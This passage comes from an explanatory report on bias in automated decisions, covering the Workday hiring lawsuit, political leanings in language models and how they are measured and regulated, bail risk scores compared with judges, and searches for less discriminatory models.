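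The most closely watched case is against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its human resources software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the company in 2023. He and the other plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate against Black people, women, disabled people and people over 40. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

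In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims against Workday under California law go ahead, even for people outside California. She also allowed a claim that Workday's software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for illness or disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools consider only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

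More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites the court filings. Workday argues that its customers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

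Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which the expert could not do because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages. Missing data can therefore protect a vendor as well as weaken an audit. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, so their suppliers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor how the systems perform after sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU's ban on indirect discrimination already applies, though it has no numerical test like the four-fifths rule. *Applied and Filtered* notes that the monitoring will be difficult for suppliers because employers hold much of the data on who applied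 and who got through.

### Why audits are still worth doing

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a doubtful system look respectable. The New York audits show this risk is real. But an auditor can find a gap without proving anyone's intentions or seeing inside the model. At pymetrics, separate counts for each job were enough to find 82 positions that needed investigation. Despite its faults, the New York law made public dozens of low impact ratios that applicants could not otherwise have discovered.

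Many of the faults also have practical remedies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. Gerchick and colleagues want a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits, which some employers had done by posting new results at the same web address as the previous year's. *Applied and Filtered* recommends continuous monitoring, which would have shown Barcelona's gap changing from year to year.

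Some problems would remain. Many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable test, and employers cannot force people to state their race.

Access to data may be harder to get than better methods. Pymetrics gave its data to independent researchers and agreed that it could not veto their findings. It now has a published record of adverse impact, while competitors that shared no data do not. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their paper may discourage other companies from cooperating. They suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of the largest online platforms.

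## Political neutrality in language models

An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by comparing the rates at which it selects people from different groups. A chatbot that answers a question about immigration selects nobody, so there are no rates to compare, and people disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like. Political bias in chatbots matters because voters consult them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice.

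### How a chatbot acquires its leanings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it on example conversations. Next, people or other AI systems compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Some developers also write rules of behaviour and reward the model for following them. Finally, the company that runs the chatbot adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the user normally doesn't see.

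Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining datasets contained 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The classifier probably did not create this imbalance, because in tests on news articles it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data (r = 0.88).

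A correlation cannot show that the text caused the positions, but Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this by experiment. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, and gave copies of it extra pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates
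- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on the other two collections had weaker effects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the copy trained on scripted news denied it and cited the "people's democracy". A model already trained on a lot of Chinese text might change less. This effect can occur without any developer intending it, because state media is free and plentiful. In one open training collection, 1.64% of the Chinese documents closely matched state-coordinated news, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia.

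The next training stages use far less text. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the three models in Ceron's study, published the data and a copy of the model from each stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the example conversations and 4.5 to 1 in the rated answers, though under 3% of either set was political. Ceron and colleagues compared the copies and found that the match between training data and political positions was mostly present after pretraining and persisted through the later stages, so the ratings did not create it.

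Further training on a small set of examples can still shift a finished model's political answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes training Gemma 3, Google's open model, on narrow subjects. The researchers then asked 159 questions, each with a left-coded and a right-coded answer. The original model picked the left-coded answer 39% of the time, compared with 26% after training on a classical music set and 44% after training on a popular music set. Answers about hobbies and practical skills hardly changed, so the training had not simply made the model erratic.

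Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers in directions that are hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their political answers substantially, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear political leaning.

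### How a reward model enlarges a majority

People cannot rate every answer by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The solution that maximises this objective is

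new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a left-leaning answer, A, to a right-leaning answer, B. The answers' scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot gave each answer half the time before training and β is 0.1, it will give A about 98% of the time afterwards. This happens because the objective rewards giving the more popular answer, not matching the raters' 60–40 split. A heavier penalty (a larger β) would weaken the effect.

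A reward model can also acquire a political leaning that no rater expressed. In a 2024 experiment, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. The models also tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

### Written rules and hidden instructions

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, rewards it in training for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait, quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude "as being a conservative nor liberal". The evidence on this step is the weakest because Anthropic's published scores are for finished models, which reflect every stage of training. To isolate the effect of the traits, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with this step and one without, and compare them.

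System prompts are much easier to test, because anyone can run the same model with and without them. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth put political questions to several models and asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether the answers seemed slanted. When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people found its answers less biased and of higher quality, according to Stanford's business school. Users saw one model's argument that removing the death penalty "promotes fairness" as left-leaning, partly because it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. With the neutral instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, not whether they were accurate.

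### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues conclude that no AI system can be completely neutral in politics. Their main points are these:

1. A moderate answer is not neutral, because moderate views are a political position too.
2. Silence is not neutral either, because inaction implicitly favours the stronger side.
3. The ideal of neutrality itself depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.
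4. Developers cannot remove every bias from the training data and the ratings.
5. Models produce answers partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular user.

The first and third points are strong objections to any claim of neutrality between all possible views. A person who thinks heretics should be silenced has no reason to regard a tolerant chatbot as neutral. The second point is less general, because if a chatbot declines to recommend a candidate in a close election, it is hard to say which candidate it has helped. The fourth describes current methods, which may improve.

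Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible. A chatbot could justify political principles without assuming that one idea of the good life is better than another, as long as people accept the values behind that approach.

They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. The information available on one side of a dispute may be worse, so a balanced answer could include more falsehoods. They add that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers on the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, told the Washington Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.

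### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues propose eight partial substitutes for neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour as a whole, and one to the range of systems people can choose from.

| Level | Technique | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Makes the model decline to answer | The user learns nothing |
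| Output | Avoidance | Has the model give related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Has the model present all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Makes the model treat all users and comparable topics alike | The model cannot tailor its help |
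| System | Reflective neutrality | Matches the model to each user's leanings | Users hear their own views repeated |
| System | System transparency | Publishes the model's leanings and their sources | Informed users can still be swayed |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Offers models with different leanings (a task for the whole industry) | Users may face confusion or misinformation |

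A system cannot be both uniformly and reflectively neutral, because uniform neutrality requires the same answer whatever the system knows about the user, while reflective neutrality requires the answer to vary with the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows that current models are some way from uniform neutrality. It added short biographies of imaginary users to survey questions and found that stating that the user was liberal or conservative moved every model's ratings towards that side. The gap between the two ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points on the study's scale. Models also failed to give usable answers more often when the user was conservative. A company whose chatbot remembers facts about its users could therefore produce such differences unintentionally.

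Neutrality through diversity is also hard to define. Fisher and colleagues define it as variance in the models' answers above some threshold. But the answers of ten far-left models and ten moderately left-wing ones could have high variance even though none of the models is conservative.

### A question of fact and a question of value

The choice of technique depends on the question. The table shows refusal, a both-sides answer and expert consensus applied to two questions: whether human activity is warming the climate, and whether the state should execute murderers.

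| Approach | Is human activity warming the climate? | Should the state execute murderers? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds a well-established finding | Takes no side, but gives the user no help in thinking about it |
| Both sides, equally weighted | Makes a settled question look open | Sets out a real disagreement |
| Expert consensus | Gives the best available answer | Informs the factual parts, but cannot settle the answer |

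A language model should clearly follow the experts on climate change. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the climate. If one party's politicians reject that finding, an accurate answer will seem to favour the other party, but changing the answer for the sake of balance would still be a mistake.

Experts on the death penalty can report how often courts convict innocent people and how strong the evidence on deterrence is. In 2012, the US National Research Council judged that evidence too weak to show whether the death penalty affects murder rates. But someone who thinks murderers deserve to die and someone who thinks no state should kill could accept all these findings and still disagree about the death penalty. Criminologists have no special authority on that moral question, so a language model does better to present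 both sides.

Many political questions mix facts and values, and somebody has to decide which values are open to debate. Fisher and colleagues asked older models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought a model should simply support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented both sides 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. Most people would not call it fair for a chatbot to treat freedom from slavery as one reasonable view among several, even if it presented both sides of every question consistently.

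### The American rule for government purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply them in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

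The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

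The specific prohibition concerns what developers intend, with exceptions for what users request or can easily find out. It therefore regulates developers' aims more than their models' effects, although the words "neutral" and "nonpartisan" could describe those effects.

| Case | Does the model lean? | Does it break the ban on intentional encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| The model picked up a leaning from web text, and nobody intended it | Yes | Probably not |
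| The developer secretly trains it to favour one party | Yes | Yes |
| The developer does the same but tells users plainly | Yes | Probably not |
| A user asks for a partisan speech and gets one | In that answer | No |
| The developer secretly trains away an accidental leaning | Less than before | Arguable |

The last case is awkward for a developer because moving a model towards the centre requires somebody to decide where the centre is, and a critic could call that an ideological judgement. The ideas criticised in the order include "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are all associated with the left, so a company that wants to keep its contracts might check more carefully for left-wing leanings than for right-wing ones.

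The memo turns the principles into contract terms. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and every new order for a language model must require compliance. Existing contracts should gain the same terms where practicable. At a minimum, an agency must ask the seller for:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the model was built and tested
- guidance for users
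- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, but it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. If a seller refuses to correct a breach, the agency should be able to end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

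Like New York's audit law, the memo mainly requires disclosure. It does not set a pass mark for any test, so an agency could accept a model with a measurable political leaning if the required documents were complete.

### The FTC's proposal for everyone else

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed in July 2026 to apply a similar idea to chatbots sold to the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC reasons in its draft that consumers expect AI systems to aim at truthful answers, so a company that steers its system towards an undisclosed ideological goal may be deceiving them. Honest mistakes would not automatically break the law. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial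 Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may avoid deception by stating clearly that it puts other aims ahead of what users would expect.

The proposal also targets state laws against discrimination. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, whose original version required companies to avoid outputs that might produce unequal results between groups. The FTC argues that a company could break federal law by quietly changing its answers to comply, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this argument could apply to training a chatbot not to discriminate against particular groups.

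The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called the draft "an important step" but wanted it to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD asks the agency to cover foreign propaganda in training data and to make companies tell users when an answer relies on hostile governments' media. The policy would then cover not only what developers intend but also influences they may not know about, like those in the Llama 2 experiment.

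The campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that there is no unaltered model to go back to, because a model is of little use until its developer has chosen how it should behave. They also argue that the First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects a newspaper's. They note that the draft singles out "so-called 'equity'" as an improper aim, and warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science. They accept that the order on government purchases may well be lawful, since the government can generally choose what it buys.

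In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address discrimination makes a system less accurate. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC's draft policy does not identify one deceived consumer.

The FTC's draft is strongest on questions of fact. If a company secretly trained a chatbot to misreport crime figures, users would have good reason to feel cheated, whatever the company's motive. The draft is much weaker on questions of value, which have no accurate answer to suppress. Correcting a bias also does not necessarily reduce accuracy. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label in the care-management algorithm, the model got better at finding sick people. The FTC did not say whether or when it would issue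 a final version of the draft.

### Three tests of political bias

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Washington Post have each published a test of political bias. Their designs have little in common.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, asking for help with opposing positions | More than two dozen policy questions |
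| Main sign of bias | Slanted, opinionated or dismissive answers, or needless refusals | Better help for one side than the other | Arguments from one side only |
| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A reporter |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores bias from 0 to 1. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, nearly 10% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

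Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests to argue opposite sides of a political issue. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens American healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens it. A model is even-handed if it gives both requests equally detailed and engaged answers. The test separately records refusals and whether the model acknowledges opposing views.

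*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test in which the Post asked models to answer each question in no more than 30 words. The reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The next table shows those results, with the breakdown from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, beside Anthropic's scores, which Fortune (2025) covered.

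| Chatbot | Even-handed in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 7% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok (Elon Musk's SpaceX) | 96% (4) | 40% (4.3) |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Llama (Meta) | 66% (4) | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (a Chinese company) | Not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
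| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | Not tested | 50% |

The four chatbots that took both tests ranked in the same order on each, even though the Post tested later versions. But three that scored well on the first test often gave one-sided answers on the second. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory.

Arya and Grok show how hard it is to give a model a chosen political leaning. Gab describes Arya as built on conservative principles, yet it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. Grok also leaned left overall, but on transgender rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on that subject, which is plausible but unproven.

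### Criticism of the Post's test

Anthropic replied that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Google said the same of Gemini's one-sided answers.

The word limit affected the results. A critic who repeated the test with the Post's instructions got similar results, but GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the added instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the shares were 17% and 9%. The Post's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT users normally see. However, every model received the same instructions, so they cannot explain the differences between models.

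The choice of questions is another problem. Few American conservatives want to conquer countries for their resources, so a model that produces arguments only against conquest does not favour the left in any real debate. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A model would have to present a weak claim as a serious one to get a perfect score on those questions.

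Counting the arguments on each side can also miss a leaning, because a model that always lists both sides and then endorses the left-wing one would look balanced. The same critic scored GPT-5.5's answers for any preference, using only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. About 73% of the answers still leaned at least slightly to the left. The Post probably exaggerated how one-sided the answers are in ordinary use, but it was right that ChatGPT leans left.

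### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Each test gives the model a different task. In a fourth kind, the model chooses between fixed answers to a political quiz. Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested seven chatbots this way and found that their answers changed little in response to politics in Washington, except for Grok's. The next table shows how four imaginary chatbots would probably do on the tests.

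| Chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic | OpenAI | Post | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues any side well on request, but gives left-wing opinions when asked a question | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gives both sides when asked a question, but argues left-wing positions better on request | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gives both sides and argues both well, but picks the left-wing option if forced to choose | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
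| Is balanced with most people, but echoes users who are angry | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The most relevant test depends on how the model is used. Anthropic's is more relevant to a student who wants help with a debating speech, and the Post's to a voter who asks a quick question. Quizzes are the least like ordinary use, and their results are unstable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that both the wording of the prompt and further training on ordinary tasks, such as summarising, significantly changed models' scores.

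The choice of grader can also change the result. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only observed that the issue was complex, whereas Claude marked the pair down because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. Neither grader made an obvious mistake, but they gave different weight to neutral language and to equal help. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports.

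A chatbot could pass all four tests and still mislead voters, because none of the tests mainly checks facts. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

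## Comparison with human decisions

The tests described so far compare a system with a standard, such as equal error rates or balanced answers. An office deciding whether to use a system also needs to know how well people would make the same decisions. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, for example, it went back to caseworkers whom the city had found in its analysis to be biased.

This comparison is the basis of the strongest defence of algorithms:

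1. Somebody has to decide who gets bail, a loan or a job, and the usual alternative to a system is a person.
2. People are biased too, and they are also inconsistent and often wrong.
3. A system that does less harm than those people is an improvement, even if it is not neutral.
4. A system's objective is written down, so its owners can inspect it and change it.
5. Therefore the test of a system is whether it improves on the people it replaces.

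The second premise has good support. A working paper co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan reports that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. The care-management algorithm illustrates the fourth premise. Changing one label removed most of its measured bias, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have been harder. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) is sceptical of much work on fairness but agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised system than in many separate human decisions. Whether the third premise holds depends on the system, and some of the best evidence comes from American courts.

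### Bail in New York City

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues published a study of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates. The model used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

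This does not prove that the model would do better overall. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released (the problem of selective labels), and judges may have had good reasons that the records omit. The researchers worked around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Since the judge released all 90, the records show whether each of those ten came to court. If six of them didn't, jailing the ten would have cut the number who missed court from 18 to 12. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same 20 people in jail.

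In the real data, the second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their defendants missed 9.9% fewer court dates. Using the model to choose the extra people to jail would have cut missed dates by 17.4%.

The researchers also simulated handing every decision to the model. This required assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, though the researchers still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions. The model could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more missed dates. The 24.7% figure measures missed court dates, although the paper's summary calls it a reduction in crime. The researchers also found reductions in every category of crime.

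| Who decides, with the same number jailed | Change in missed court dates | Black or Hispanic share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 88.9% |
| Model | −24.7% | 90.1% |
| Model, with equal jailing rates for each group | −23.0% | 82.0% |

Without a fairness constraint, the model slightly increased the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic. Requiring equal jailing rates across racial groups reduced that share and kept most of the gain. The reduction in racial disparity therefore came from a constraint that people chose to add, which supports the claim that a written objective is easier to change than a judge's habits.

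The simulation assumes that the court follows the model in every case. In practice, judges usually see a score and then decide for themselves.

### What judges did with risk scores

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that this led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They also found that judges were lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending.

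Those judges were not necessarily bad at predicting. A judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. In that case, the judge and the algorithm have different objectives, and a comparison based only on reoffending counts the judge's leniency as a mistake.

Kentucky's courts used a points system to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a score of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, and that judges saw only the level. A defendant might get seven points for having another case pending, and two each for being new to the area, past misdemeanours and a history of drug use. The total would be 13, which is moderate risk. Having no steady means of support would add one point and make the defendant high risk.

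In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Until then, judges had done so in only 32% of such cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared how decisions changed for defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off. The score's formula had stayed the same, so a change only below the cut-off would point to the recommendation as the cause. The law also told judges to consider the scores, which they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased releases without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off.

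Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because the legislature would share it. Judges had less reason to fear blame for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, since nobody can see that mistake.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. An audit of the scores alone would not have shown this difference.

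A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's result, since some defendants released without money bail could have paid it and gone home anyway.

Judges can also respond to the same kind of information differently depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, some with an estimated risk of reoffending and some without.

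| Probability of a jail or prison sentence | Without the risk estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The judges were harsher on the affluent defendant when they had no estimate, but harsher on the poorer one when they were given it. Real sentencing may differ, because these judges knew that nobody would go to prison.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a risk assessment in some real cases and not in others. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported that the assessment did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have made them worse. The New York study tested a different model in a different court, so the two results are compatible, but a good result for one algorithm does not show that algorithms in general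 do better than judges.

### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

A developer can train a hundred versions of a model and keep the fairest, which a court cannot do with a judge. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the model's random starting values, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate but select different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

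Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 600 in the first group and 500 in the second would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First group: good and bad loans approved | 540 and 140 | 500 and 100 |
| Second group: good and bad loans approved | 350 and 50 | 400 and 100 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rates | 68% and 40% | 60% and 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.59 | 0.83 |

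Both models make 400 mistakes, but only the second passes the four-fifths rule. A bank that uses the first cannot defend the gap by saying that accuracy required it.

This matters in American disparate-impact cases, because a company with a good business reason for a practice can still lose if the person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective". Emily Black and colleagues argue that, because of model multiplicity, companies themselves should have to make a reasonable search for one.

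Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They show that good results on existing data are not enough. Someone could write a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new, but it would be useless to a bank.

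They also calculate when accuracy really does force a gap. If both kinds of mistake count equally, their result reduces to

highest accuracy with equal selection rates = 1 − (smaller group's share of applicants × difference in base rates)

In the bank's case, a perfect model would approve 60% of one group and 50% of the other. Equalising the rates would mean getting 100 of the 2,000 applicants wrong, which limits accuracy to 1 − (0.5 × 0.1), or 95%. A bank with 80% accuracy is far below that limit. But the limit is calculated as if the bank already knew who would repay, so it doesn't show what accuracy the bank could achieve in practice.

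Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in the worst case. Laufer and colleagues don't think this excuses companies from searching, because a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that is nearly as good.

They then tried a simple search on two standard datasets. They retrained a model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on new data. On a dataset of American incomes, the search reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. For one type of model, accuracy also improved slightly. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, none of the reductions on new data was statistically significant.

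A company that searches honestly may also reject the model that later proves fairest. For the most accurate type of model in the income data, the search picked the version with the smallest gap on new data only 30–37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for considering and rejecting a less discriminatory model.

A company cannot keep retraining a model forever in search of a less discriminatory version. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a stopping rule based on an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on what further retraining could achieve. A company could show a court that it followed this rule as evidence of good faith. But the rule covers only retraining, so a company could satisfy it with a model that predicts the wrong thing, such as the cost of patients'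 care instead of their health.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems. They use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. COMPAS is an example. A program that applies a welfare rule written by officials is not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

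1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. Seven common flaws undermine those claims.
3. The flaws come from the basic steps of building such a system, so technical changes cannot remove them without losing what makes the approach attractive.
4. A system that has power over people must at least meet its stated goals to be legitimate.
5. Therefore such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

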